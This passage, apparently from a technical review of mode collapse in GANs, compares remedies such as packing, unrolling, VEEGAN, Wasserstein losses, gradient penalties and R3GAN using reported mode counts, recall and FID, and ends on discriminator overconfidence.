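| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A's distance is 1 − 0.8ᵐ, and Lin, Khetan and colleagues proved that no generator starting from a distance of 0.2 can have a larger one. They also proved that strong mode collapse in general puts a generator near this upper limit. The proofs assume an unrestricted discriminator, unlimited data and a loss equal to the total variation distance rather than the usual logarithmic loss.

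In the main test on Stacked MNIST, the DCGAN covered 78.9 of the 1,000 modes without packing. With packs of two, three or four samples, it covered all 1,000 in each of the ten trials per pack size, and the reverse KL divergence fell from 4.50 to between 0.06 and 0.07. Some other ordinary GANs also cover all 1,000 modes, so the stronger evidence for packing is the improvement over the unpacked DCGAN, which used the same generator and training schedule.

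The calculation above doesn't fully explain that improvement. A generator that covers 79 modes evenly already has a distance of 0.921 from the data, and packing in pairs raises it only to 0.994. Packing may help earlier in training, before so many modes are lost, or through the gradients that G receives. With packing, D's slope at one image depends on the other images in the pack, so two identical images in different packs can move in different directions.

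The benefit was not limited to one network or loss:

- With much smaller networks and a quarter-sized discriminator, packs of two, three and four raised coverage from 78.5 modes to 484.5, 601.3 and 667.4.
- With a half-sized discriminator, coverage rose from 487.7 to 840.7, 866.6 and 820.2, so the largest packs were not the best.
- A Wasserstein GAN improved from 314.3 modes to 927.6 with pairs and 965.7 with packs of four.
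- In the birthday paradox test on faces, packing in pairs reduced the share of batches with duplicates to between 0% and 33%, from at least 42% without packing.

Packing also requires few extra weights. Packs of four added 14,400 to the DCGAN discriminator's 4.3 million, an increase of 0.3%. To check whether the extra weights explained the improvement, Lin, Khetan and colleagues varied the discriminator's width on the grid of 25 clusters. Width had little effect, while packing clearly increased the number of clusters covered. Packing did not improve sample quality, measured as the share of samples that fell close to a cluster.

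### Unrolled GANs

The unrolled GAN of Metz and colleagues leaves D as it is and changes what G minimises. Before each update of G, the algorithm simulates K updates of D:

$$\theta_D^{0} = \theta_D, \qquad \theta_D^{k+1} = \theta_D^{k} + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^{k})}{\partial \theta_D^{k}}$$

Here f is the value function, $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the weights of the two networks, and η is the learning rate. G then minimises a surrogate loss, which is the value it would get against the simulated discriminator:

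$$f_K(\theta_G, \theta_D) = f\big(\theta_G,\; \theta_D^{K}(\theta_G, \theta_D)\big)$$

D itself takes one ordinary step from its actual weights, and the algorithm discards the simulated ones.

The simulated weights depend on G, so the gradient of the surrogate loss has two terms:

$$\frac{d f_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^{K})}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^{K})}{\partial \theta_D^{K}}\,\frac{d\theta_D^{K}}{d\theta_G}$$

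The first term treats the simulated discriminator as fixed. Training D for K extra steps before each update of G gives only this term. The second term, which ordinary training leaves out, accounts for how D's response would change if G changed. If G moves towards a single point, D will lower its score there, and the second term adds that future loss to G's current gradient. The second term is zero once D reaches its optimum, because small changes in D's weights then no longer affect f.

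In the game V = xy, the effect is easy to calculate. The second player's simulated steps move y to y + Kηx, so the surrogate loss is xy + Kηx². The first player's equation changes from dx/dt = −y to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y - 2K\eta x$$

The extra part, half of which comes from the missing term, acts like friction and turns the endless circle into an inward spiral. With η = 0.1 and K = 1, the distance from the equilibrium falls by almost half on each circuit. With K = 10, the players approach the equilibrium without circling it.

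On Stacked MNIST with a quarter-sized discriminator, the number of modes covered rose from 30.6 without unrolling to 65.4 with one step, 236.4 with five and 327.2 with ten. But the mode count makes this improvement look larger than it was. The reverse KL divergence fell only from 5.99 to 4.66, and a generator that covered nine or ten modes evenly would also score 4.66. Most of the 327 modes must therefore have appeared very rarely. The last column of the table gives this equivalent number for each method with the quarter-sized discriminator:

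| Method | Modes covered | Reverse KL | Equivalent number of evenly covered modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN (Metz and colleagues) | 30.6 | 5.99 | 2.5 |
| Unrolled GAN, 10 steps | 327.2 | 4.66 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary GAN (Lin, Khetan and colleagues) | 78.5 | 5.21 | 5.5 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264.1 | 3.32 | 36 |
| Packs of four | 667.4 | 1.81 | 164 |

Lin, Khetan and colleagues produced the last three rows and trained their models five times as long as Metz and colleagues, so the comparison between packing and unrolling isn't entirely fair. But their ordinary GAN trained for the same time as their packed version and did far worse. Minibatch discrimination also had the advantage of a larger discriminator, with 1.2 million weights compared with 747 for packs of four.

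Unrolling helped less with larger discriminators. Metz and colleagues think it effectively increases D's capacity, which matters most when D is weak. A single step of unrolling sometimes made results worse. With the half-sized discriminator, it lowered the average number of modes from 628.0 to 523.6, although results varied widely between runs. On coloured digits, one step increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated colours from 0.034 to 0.050 for the largest GAN, while ten steps reduced it to 0.025. Metz and colleagues suspect that one step introduces oscillations.

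The main drawback of unrolled GANs is that computation grows linearly with the number of simulated steps, because G's gradient has to pass back through each of them. *VEEGAN* (Srivastava et al., 2017) reports that unrolled GANs with five steps were a few orders of magnitude slower than the other methods tested on small artificial datasets.

### Recovering the latent code

VEEGAN adds a third network, the reconstructor F, which reverses G by turning an image into a latent code. VEEGAN trains F to turn real images into codes that follow a normal distribution and to recover the code z from the generated image G(z). If G has dropped a mode, F can't fully do both.

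Suppose a latent code is a single number, the data consist of two equally common modes, A and B, and G produces only A. If F maps the real data to a normal distribution, it might map A to negative codes and B to positive ones. Half of G's codes are positive, but all its images belong to A, so F maps them all to negative numbers. The squared error for each positive code z is then at least z², so the average error over all codes is at least 0.5. A generator that produced A from negative codes and B from positive ones could reduce the error to zero.

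Each round of training has three parts:

1. D sees pairs of codes and images. It learns to tell a latent code and its generated image from a real image and the code that F gives it.
2. F's weights change to reduce the squared error between z and F(G(z)).
3. G's weights change to reduce the same error and to make its pairs look real to D.

VEEGAN's reconstruction error doesn't pass through D, so G still receives a signal where D is flat. Srivastava and colleagues contrast this with ALI, which also trains a network to map images to codes but learns only through D. On Stacked MNIST, VEEGAN covered 150 modes, ALI 16 and an ordinary DCGAN 99. On ten clusters in 1,200 dimensions, VEEGAN covered 5.5 on average, and no other method covered more than 3.

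Srivastava and colleagues compare codes rather than images because squared difference is a natural measure of error for normally distributed numbers, while pixel differences tend to favour blurry images. A variant that reconstructed images produced meaningless samples on CIFAR-10. They proved that VEEGAN recovers the data distribution if the networks are powerful enough and training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

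In practice, VEEGAN missed 850 modes of Stacked MNIST, far more than PacGAN with a similar generator. One possible reason is that the published algorithm updates F only to reduce the reconstruction error. Apart from brief pretraining, no step directly trains F to spread real images over the normal distribution, and that spreading is what would reveal a missing mode.

The pairing regulariser, which Lin, Huang and Liu introduced in 2026, also tests whether the output reveals the code, but it turns the test into a matching task. G makes B images from a batch of B latent codes. An extra network gives every combination of image i and code j a similarity score, $s_{ij}$, and the loss measures how well these scores identify the right code for each image:

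$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly differences between scores affect the loss. G and the extra network both train to reduce this loss, while D trains as usual. If 64 codes all produce the same image, the network can do no better than chance, and the loss is at least ln 64, or about 4.16. If they produce eight distinct images, with eight codes each, the lowest possible loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. The loss approaches zero only when every image identifies its code.

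The matching network isn't given real data, so it can penalise repetition but can't detect which modes are missing. In the experiment with several clusters in a plane, pairing alone spread the samples out within clusters but left one cluster uncovered. Adding a gradient penalty raised recall to 0.957 and coverage to 0.861, while neither method alone exceeded 0.5 on either score.

On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, pairing raised coverage and improved FID from 9.22 to 8.60. Doubling the weight of the pairing loss raised coverage by less than 0.01 more and lowered precision from 0.677 to 0.650. With adaptive augmentation, which alters the images shown to D to stop it from overfitting, the gain almost disappeared. Coverage rose from 0.780 to 0.784 and FID improved from 3.19 to 3.12. Lin, Huang and Liu argue that augmentation hides the collapse without curing it. That may be true, but their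 results give little reason to add pairing to a GAN that already uses augmentation.

The loss also only requires that a network can tell the images apart, so G could in principle satisfy it with differences too small for people to notice. Demanding large differences has risks too. Lin, Huang and Liu also tested MS-GAN, which rewards G for increasing the distances between its samples. On the grid of 25 clusters, its precision was only 0.354, compared with 0.634 for an ordinary GAN with the same gradient penalty. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, its coverage was 0.46, compared with 0.637 for the GAN without the extra reward.

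### What current GANs use

Minibatch standard deviation has lasted longest in practice. The StyleGAN series uses this layer to increase variety, which StyleGAN's gradient penalty can reduce. In 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that StyleGAN's design was still the common basis of leading GANs, including large text-to-image models such as GigaGAN. Their own GAN, R3GAN, omits the layer. They removed it and nine other features from StyleGAN2, and FID on faces rose from 7.52 to 12.46. A new loss and modern network layers then lowered FID to 7.05. Because they removed all ten features together, the layer's individual effect is unknown.

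R3GAN doesn't seem to need it. After full training on the same faces, its recall was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2. On Stacked MNIST, StyleGAN2 covered 940 of the 1,000 modes with a reverse KL of 0.42, while R3GAN covered all of them with one of 0.029.

Huang and colleagues also avoid batch normalisation, which Salimans and colleagues had credited with helping to prevent collapse. They say it often cripples training by making samples depend on one another, and that it conflicts with gradient penalties and the relativistic loss, which assume the discriminator handles each sample independently. Minibatch standard deviation creates a similar dependence, yet StyleGAN successfully combines it with a gradient penalty.

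The 2025 comparison includes PacGAN and VEEGAN only as older baselines, with 992 and 150 modes respectively, and omits unrolled GANs. R3GAN instead relies on its loss to cover the modes, but that loss can still leave intra-mode collapse, the problem that pairing is meant to address.

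## Remedies that change the loss or smooth the discriminator

G learns about the data only through D's gradient at G's samples. That gradient can be almost zero where a sample lies far from the data, or so large near the data that the sample overshoots. Several remedies therefore replace the loss, limit how fast D's score can change, or do both. Researchers designed most of them to stabilize training, but a stable GAN can still produce samples that lack variety.

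### The Wasserstein distance

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed that G should minimise the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$W = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

Each γ is a plan for turning the generator's distribution into the data's. It specifies how much probability moves from each generated point y to each real point x. W is the smallest average distance moved under any of these plans.

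Suppose that every real example is the number 0 and that G always produces the number θ. Any plan has to move all the probability a distance |θ|, so W = |θ|. A perfect discriminator outputs 1 at 0 and 0 at θ, which makes the value function zero. The value function under the best D equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, however close θ is to 0:

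| θ | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of W is 1 on one side of the data and −1 on the other, so a gradient step moves θ towards 0 from any distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is constant wherever θ is not 0, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to improve G. Arjovsky and colleagues used two parallel line segments in their example and got the same values. They also proved that W changes continuously with G's weights whenever G's output does, which is not true of the Jensen–Shannon or KL divergence.

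Finding the cheapest plan for a collection of photographs is impractical, but an equivalent formula uses a discriminator. Let h(x) be D's raw score, before any sigmoid. Then

$$W = \sup_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[h(G(z))]$$

where h can be any function that satisfies the Lipschitz condition |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖. The condition limits the slope to 1. Without it, D could widen the gap between the two averages indefinitely by multiplying all its scores by a large number. In the example with θ above 0, the best choice is h(x) = −x, which gives the data a score of 0 and the generated point a score of −θ. The slope is −1 everywhere, so the signal to G is equally strong at every distance.

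The Wasserstein distance also removes one of the barriers between modes. Suppose two real points, A and B, are a distance s apart, and both generated points are on A. Under the ordinary loss and the best D, moving one generated point off A raises the value until the point lands on B. The Wasserstein distance starts at s/2 and falls to (s − t)/2 when one point has moved a distance t towards B, so every step towards B reduces it. If both points move together, however, the distance stays at s/2 all the way to B. Separating the samples therefore lowers the loss, but G's shared weights may still move them as a group.

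### Weight clipping and the first claims about mode collapse

Arjovsky and colleagues limited D's slope by clipping each of its weights to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update. A network with bounded weights has a bounded slope, although the bound is an unknown constant K instead of 1. At best, D then estimates K times the distance, which only rescales the gradient. The algorithm updates D five times for each update of G.

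"Wasserstein GAN" calls weight clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the Lipschitz condition, but keeps it because it was simple and already worked well. A wide clipping range makes it harder to train the discriminator to its optimum because the weights take a long time to reach their limits, while a narrow range can make gradients vanish in a network with many layers. Training also became unstable at times with high learning rates or with optimisers that use momentum, such as Adam.

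*Wasserstein GAN* attributes mode collapse to the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator. An ordinary discriminator loses its gradient when trained to its optimum, but a Wasserstein discriminator does not, and the paper claims that training it to its optimum makes it "impossible to collapse modes". Arjovsky and colleagues also report no evidence of mode collapse in any experiment with the new method.

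Those experiments compared pages of generated bedroom images from three generator designs. With a simple fully connected generator, the ordinary GAN visibly collapsed and the Wasserstein GAN did not, but the comparison included no count of modes. The argument also assumes an optimal D, which five updates don't guarantee. For any fixed h, G's best response is still to produce only the point with the highest score. Lin, Khetan and colleagues later trained a Wasserstein GAN on Stacked MNIST, and it missed more than two thirds of the modes.

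The claim that the loss measures progress had better support. In the Wasserstein runs, the estimated distance fell as the pictures improved, while an ordinary GAN's estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence often stayed near its maximum even as its pictures improved.

### One-centred penalties and spectral normalisation

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, reported that Wasserstein GANs sometimes still produced poor samples or failed to converge, and they traced many of these failures to clipping. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that clipping biases D towards functions that are much too simple. Gulrajani and colleagues replaced it with a gradient penalty, a term added to D's loss:

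$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\Big[\big(\lVert \nabla h(\hat{x})\rVert - 1\big)^2\Big], \qquad \hat{x} = \varepsilon x + (1-\varepsilon)\,G(z)$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each pair of a real and a generated sample, the algorithm draws a random ε between 0 and 1 to pick a point on the straight line between them, then measures D's slope at that point. The target slope is 1 because an optimal Wasserstein discriminator has a slope of 1 along such lines. A slope of 3 gives a penalty of 4λ, and a slope of 0.5 gives 0.25λ. The penalty is called one-centred because it is zero only when the slope is 1, so even a flat D receives a penalty of λ.

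The resulting method, WGAN-GP, trained many kinds of network, including one with 101 layers, with almost no tuning. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, it covers 959 of the 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST, with a reverse KL divergence of 0.73. The missing modes account for only about 0.04 of that divergence. The rest arises because WGAN-GP produces many of the modes it covers far too rarely or too often. A generator that covered only 482 modes, but evenly, would have the same divergence.

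*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) limits D's slope through its weights instead. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. For example, a layer that triples its input in one direction and halves it in another has a spectral norm of 3. After the division, it leaves the first direction unchanged and shrinks the second to a sixth. No layer can then stretch its input, and if the steps between layers can't either, the slope of the whole network is at most 1. This limit holds for every input, whereas the gradient penalty acts only at the points the algorithm samples.

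Spectral normalisation requires little computation. Miyato and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a third image collection, and obtained images as good as or better than those from earlier stabilisation methods. That result concerns quality. For variety, *EmbeddGAN* (2026) gives the recall of three older designs after 500 passes through the data:

| Dataset | DCGAN | WGAN-GP | Spectral normalisation |
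|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.472 | 0.483 | 0.328 |
| CelebA faces | 0.376 | 0.495 | 0.471 |

Smoothing the discriminator doesn't reliably make the generator's samples more varied. Both smoothing methods are associated with higher recall on faces, but they make little difference on digits. On CIFAR-10, the GAN with spectral normalisation has much lower recall than the plain DCGAN.

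### A comparison with equal tuning

Authors usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, tried to remove that advantage. They trained seven kinds of GAN with the same generator design and gave each the same search budget, 100 random combinations of settings per dataset. They then retrained the best combination 50 times from different random starting weights. Repeating the whole study would take about 6.85 years on one processor of the time. The table gives the average FID for five of the losses:

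| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least-squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein, clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the methods reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating loss from 2014. But the Wasserstein loss with clipping had a better average score than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, although the difference on MNIST is much smaller than the variation between runs. With a gradient penalty instead of clipping, the Wasserstein loss gave the best result on faces and the worst of any GAN on MNIST.

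The stronger finding is that a poor method with a large hyperparameter search budget could beat a good method with a small one. With a small budget, no comparison between methods reached statistical significance. If a new loss improves FID by a few points in its inventors' own experiments, the gain may therefore come from tuning.

The study provides less evidence about mode collapse because it didn't count modes. FID does respond to missing modes, which Lucic and colleagues confirmed by comparing real images from all ten classes with real images from only a few. But the averages leave out outlier runs, usually severe mode collapses or training failures, so they understate how often a loss fails. In a separate test on artificial pictures of triangles, for which precision and recall can be approximated directly, both the non-saturating loss and the Wasserstein loss with clipping achieved high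 precision and recall. All the results come from one generator design and fairly simple images, and Lucic and colleagues acknowledged that larger networks and harder data might reveal bigger differences.

### Zero-centred penalties and the Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues studied whether training settles down once G is nearly right. At equilibrium D gives every real input the same score, so it needs no slope there at all. They proposed two simple penalties that are lowest when D is flat:

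$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert\nabla h(x)\rVert^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert\nabla h(G(z))\rVert^2\big]$$

The R1 penalty applies at real samples and the R2 penalty at generated ones. Both simplify an earlier penalty that other researchers derived as an approximation to adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs.

The Dirac-GAN, in which G has to move a single point θ to data at 0, shows what the penalties do. D's raw score is ψx, with the same slope ψ everywhere, so both penalties reduce to γψ²/2. Near the equilibrium, minimax training with infinitely small steps follows

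$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{\psi}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\frac{\theta}{2} - \gamma\psi$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\gamma\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} - \frac{\theta}{4}$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with γ as the friction. Without a penalty there is no friction, so the two networks circle forever. The penalty keeps flattening D, so the push on the point is weaker when it reaches the data.

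The eigenvalues of the system determine how fast the motion dies out:

$$\lambda_{1,2} = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}$$

For any positive γ, both eigenvalues have a negative real part, so training converges. With γ = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium falls by almost half on each circuit. At γ = 1, the square root is zero and θ returns to the data without circling. Larger values of γ slow training, and at γ = 5 the final approach is about as slow as at γ = 0.1.

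The one-centred penalty keeps D sloped even after θ has reached the data, because the penalty is lowest when ψ is 1 or −1. Under the Wasserstein loss, the best slope is −1 when θ is above 0 and 1 when it is below, so D has to reverse completely each time θ crosses the data. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of D updates generally fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN, and found that WGAN-GP fails too. They acknowledged that WGAN-GP had nevertheless worked well in practice and left the explanation to future research.

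They also proved that R1 or R2 makes training converge for more general networks, including when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as photographs probably do. The theorem assumes that training starts close to an equilibrium, that G can reproduce the data exactly, and that D can detect any departure from the data. It does not cover how training gets that close.

In experiments on two-dimensional data, the two penalties did slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. The difference was larger on images. Without a penalty, GANs trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or on large pictures of faces quickly collapsed, while R1 made training stable. Instability therefore causes some collapse. But samples still bunched up with R1 in the ring experiment by Lin, Huang and Liu, so damping doesn't prevent every form of collapse.

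### The relativistic pairing loss

R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2024 conference and posted online in January 2025, combines R1 and R2 with a loss that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had introduced in 2018. In this relativistic pairing loss, D compares a real sample with a generated one. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(x) - h(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

where σ is the sigmoid. G's usual loss has the same form with the two scores swapped, so G tries to make its sample score higher than the real one.

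If D gives a real image a raw score of 2 and a generated image a score of −1, the gap is 3. The sigmoid of that gap is about 0.95, which is D's probability that it has ordered the pair correctly. Scores of 102 and 99 give the same result. Because the loss depends only on gaps, the sigmoid of a single score no longer estimates the probability that an image is real, and all the scores can drift up or down together. *Adversarial Flow Models*, which uses the loss with both penalties, adds another term to keep the scores centred.

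Huang and colleagues explain that pairing effectively gives each real sample its own boundary, which removes the bad minima that a single shared boundary creates.

Pairing doesn't guarantee convergence. In the Dirac-GAN the real point always has a score of 0, so comparing the generated point with it changes the loss only by a constant, and training circles the equilibrium exactly as before. Huang and colleagues used this case to prove that the relativistic loss can fail to converge without a penalty, and noted that Jolicoeur-Martineau had already found that it performed poorly in experiments. They also extended Mescheder and colleagues' theorem to prove that adding R1 or R2 makes training converge near an equilibrium. Their assumptions are almost the same, but D may give the data any constant score, not only 0.

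### Stability and diversity on Stacked MNIST

Huang and colleagues tested the loss and the penalties separately on Stacked MNIST, with small residual networks that had no normalisation layers. The last column gives the number of evenly covered modes that would produce the same reverse KL divergence:

| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered | Reverse KL | Equivalent number of even modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
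| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.0781 | 925 |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.9270 | 396 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | training diverged | – | – |
| Classic | R1 only | training diverged | – | – |

The results show that stability and diversity are different problems. Adding R2 stopped training from diverging regardless of the loss, but only the relativistic loss then recovered all the modes, and it produced them in much more even proportions.

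Training diverged even though, by the theorem, R1 alone is enough near an equilibrium. Varying the strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100 didn't prevent this, and D's gradient on generated samples exploded in each failed run. Huang and colleagues point out that training starts far from the equilibrium, when generated images look nothing like real ones. A powerful D can then be flat at every real image and extremely steep at the generated ones, where R1 doesn't apply. R2 limits the slope at the generated images, where G receives its gradient.

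Whether R2 is needed probably depends on the networks. In the same paper, a simplified StyleGAN2 trained stably on faces with R1 alone, and the StyleGAN series has used R1 successfully for years. The table also has no row for R2 alone. The difference between the two losses is easier to interpret because the networks and penalties stayed the same, but it was measured on one dataset, in which all modes are equally common.

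### R3GAN on photographs

Huang and colleagues built R3GAN on this loss. On FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, it has an FID of 2.75 at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It also beats the diffusion models in their comparison, the best of which scores 4.98 and needs 200 network evaluations per image. StyleGAN-XL, a later StyleGAN model, has a lower FID of 2.19. But its discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet, and so does the FID calculation. This overlap gives StyleGAN-XL an advantage in FID that doesn't show up when people judge the images.

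Most of R3GAN's improvement on faces came from its architecture. In short training runs that started from a stripped-down StyleGAN2, the new loss lowered FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and modern network layers then lowered it to 7.05, so the loss accounts for about 15% of the total reduction. The R3GAN paper suggests that the old architecture was limiting the model, and argues that the stable loss made it possible to replace that architecture. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include the new architecture trained with the old loss.

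R3GAN's recall scores fit its Stacked MNIST result better than its FID does. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN reached a recall of 0.57, while StyleGAN-XL reached 0.47 despite a slightly lower FID. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, a large GAN from 2018, and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

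### Later uses and criticisms

Other groups soon adopted the loss, often as one part of a larger system. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN to help a diffusion model produce good images in fewer steps. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies it to embryo images. *AgentGarten* (2026) uses a discriminator with the relativistic loss to compare rendered video with real clips. The discriminator is a small trainable network on top of a large frozen one, and the paper describes a way to compute R1 and R2 exactly with less computation for this setup.

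Unlike these systems, one ablation shows how much the loss contributes. *One-Step Diffusion Transformer for Controllable Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2025) compares three versions of a model that sharpens low-resolution photographs. FID was 119.28 with no adversarial loss, 142.93 with the ordinary GAN loss and 101.49 with the relativistic one. The ordinary loss made the results too smooth. But a sharpened photograph has to match its input, so the test can't show whether the relativistic loss prevents mode dropping.

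Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, addressed the question of scale that Huang and colleagues had left open. They used R3GAN's loss with approximate versions of its penalties to train transformer networks on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and reached an FID of 2.18 with one network evaluation per image. But a convergence proof that applies near the equilibrium doesn't guarantee stable training for large networks, and simply enlarging the networks made training less stable and left the early layers of G underused. They therefore had to supervise G's intermediate layers and adjust the learning rate to the width of the network.

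The relativistic loss can be very erratic without suitable penalties. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) reports that relativistic GANs were generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs. With a DCGAN design on MNIST, their FID averaged 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3, so some runs failed badly. Adding a gradient regulariser did not improve the MNIST average, which was then 111.5, but it improved FID slightly on CIFAR-10, from 21.0 to 19.6.

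*When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (He, 2026) tested whether a stable GAN could help fill gaps in time series, such as weather records. The adapted R3GAN trained stably and greatly improved on crude guesses that filled each gap with zero or the average. When it started from straight lines drawn across the gaps, however, the error changed by an average of less than 1%. These were single runs with differing settings, and none had a matching run without the discriminator, so the cause remains unclear. The task also rewards accuracy at each point and doesn't measure variety.

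Lin, Huang and Liu found intra-mode collapse in R3GAN on simple two-dimensional data, which is still the criticism most relevant to mode collapse. Counting modes on Stacked MNIST can't detect this kind of collapse.

### Whether recent GANs still drop modes on large datasets

Nobody can count the modes of ImageNet, so the evidence comes mainly from recall. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) collects published scores for 256-by-256 images:

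| Model | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | flow | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The older GAN covered less than half as much of the data as the multi-step models, while StyleGAN-XL (2022) came close to them. All four models receive the class of the image to generate, so the missing variety is probably mostly within classes. If a GAN's samples came from truncated latent codes, its recall would also understate what it had learned.

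A generator can have a good FID and still cover too little of the data. *One Pass Is Not Enough* measured similar FIDs on CIFAR-10 for StyleGAN-XL (1.86) and the diffusion model EDM (1.96), but StyleGAN-XL's recall was 0.467 and EDM's was 0.618. The FID of 2.18 that Hyun, Lee and Heo obtained on ImageNet therefore can't show how much of the data their generator covers. Factors other than the loss also affect recall. Replacing the small network that processes StyleGAN2's latent codes, without changing the training method, raised recall on photographs of animal faces from 0.507 to 0.565.

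Recall can also overstate how much of the real data a model covers. *CADMA* (2026) describes a stricter score that matches each generated sample to at most one nearby real sample, so a few samples can't make a whole region count as covered. To test it, the researchers started with seven equal clusters and gradually moved generated samples from six of them into the seventh. Ordinary recall differed from the correct value by 0.206 on average, and the new score by 0.019. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the errors were 0.252 and 0.039. Many of the older scores stayed high even after most of the samples had left their clusters, so GANs and diffusion models with high published recall may still be severely imbalanced.

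Whole classes can still disappear when the data are unbalanced. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that a GAN trained without class labels may completely ignore the rarest classes, and gives a DCGAN with spectral normalisation as an example. Most large photograph collections contain many rare kinds of image, but Stacked MNIST doesn't test for this failure because its 1,000 modes are equally common.

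## Why a discriminator can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs

The loss of a discriminator D depends only on its scores for real data and generated samples, so it doesn't prevent D from giving other inputs scores close to 0 or 1. Common network designs encourage these extreme scores. One-sided label smoothing and instance noise are meant to make D less confident, but neither controls its scores far from the training data.

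### What counts as overconfidence

Discriminator overconfidence means extreme scores on out-of-distribution inputs, but an input can be new to D without being out-of-distribution. A fresh sample from the current generator follows the same distribution as the samples in D's latest update, and a held-out real photograph follows the same distribution as the training photographs. D* has a definite value for both, so D's score can be accurate or inaccurate. If D gives 0.95 to its training photographs and 0.3 to held-out ones, it has overfitted. But no correct score exists when a discriminator trained on faces receives an X-ray or an image of random noise. Which inputs are unfamiliar also changes during training, because each update of G shifts its samples slightly away from those D has just learned to score.

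Overconfidence also differs from being wrong. If D* is 0.75 at some input, a score of 0.99 is too extreme but still on the correct side of 0.5, while a score of 0.4 is moderate but on the wrong side. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describe discriminators that often give proper results with too much confidence, a problem the notes attribute to neural-network classifiers in general.

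On familiar data, such a fault is poor calibration. But a discriminator can be perfectly calibrated there and still give 0.99 to random noise.

An extreme score isn't always overconfident. D is right to reject G's poor early samples with near certainty.

D learns to separate real data from generated samples and, as Arjovsky and Bottou point out, not from everything else. A score near 0 means that the input is far more likely to come from G than from the data. Training provides no evidence of that for random noise, even though noise is clearly not a photograph. If half of D's training inputs are real, the score for noise that assumes nothing further is 0.5.

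### Where the loss has no effect

At an input where the real density a and the generated density b are both zero, the value function's term $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ is zero for every score y that D could assign. The formula for the optimal discriminator D*, a/(a + b), becomes 0/0. The objective therefore doesn't favour a score of 0.5 over a score of 0.999, however long D is trained.

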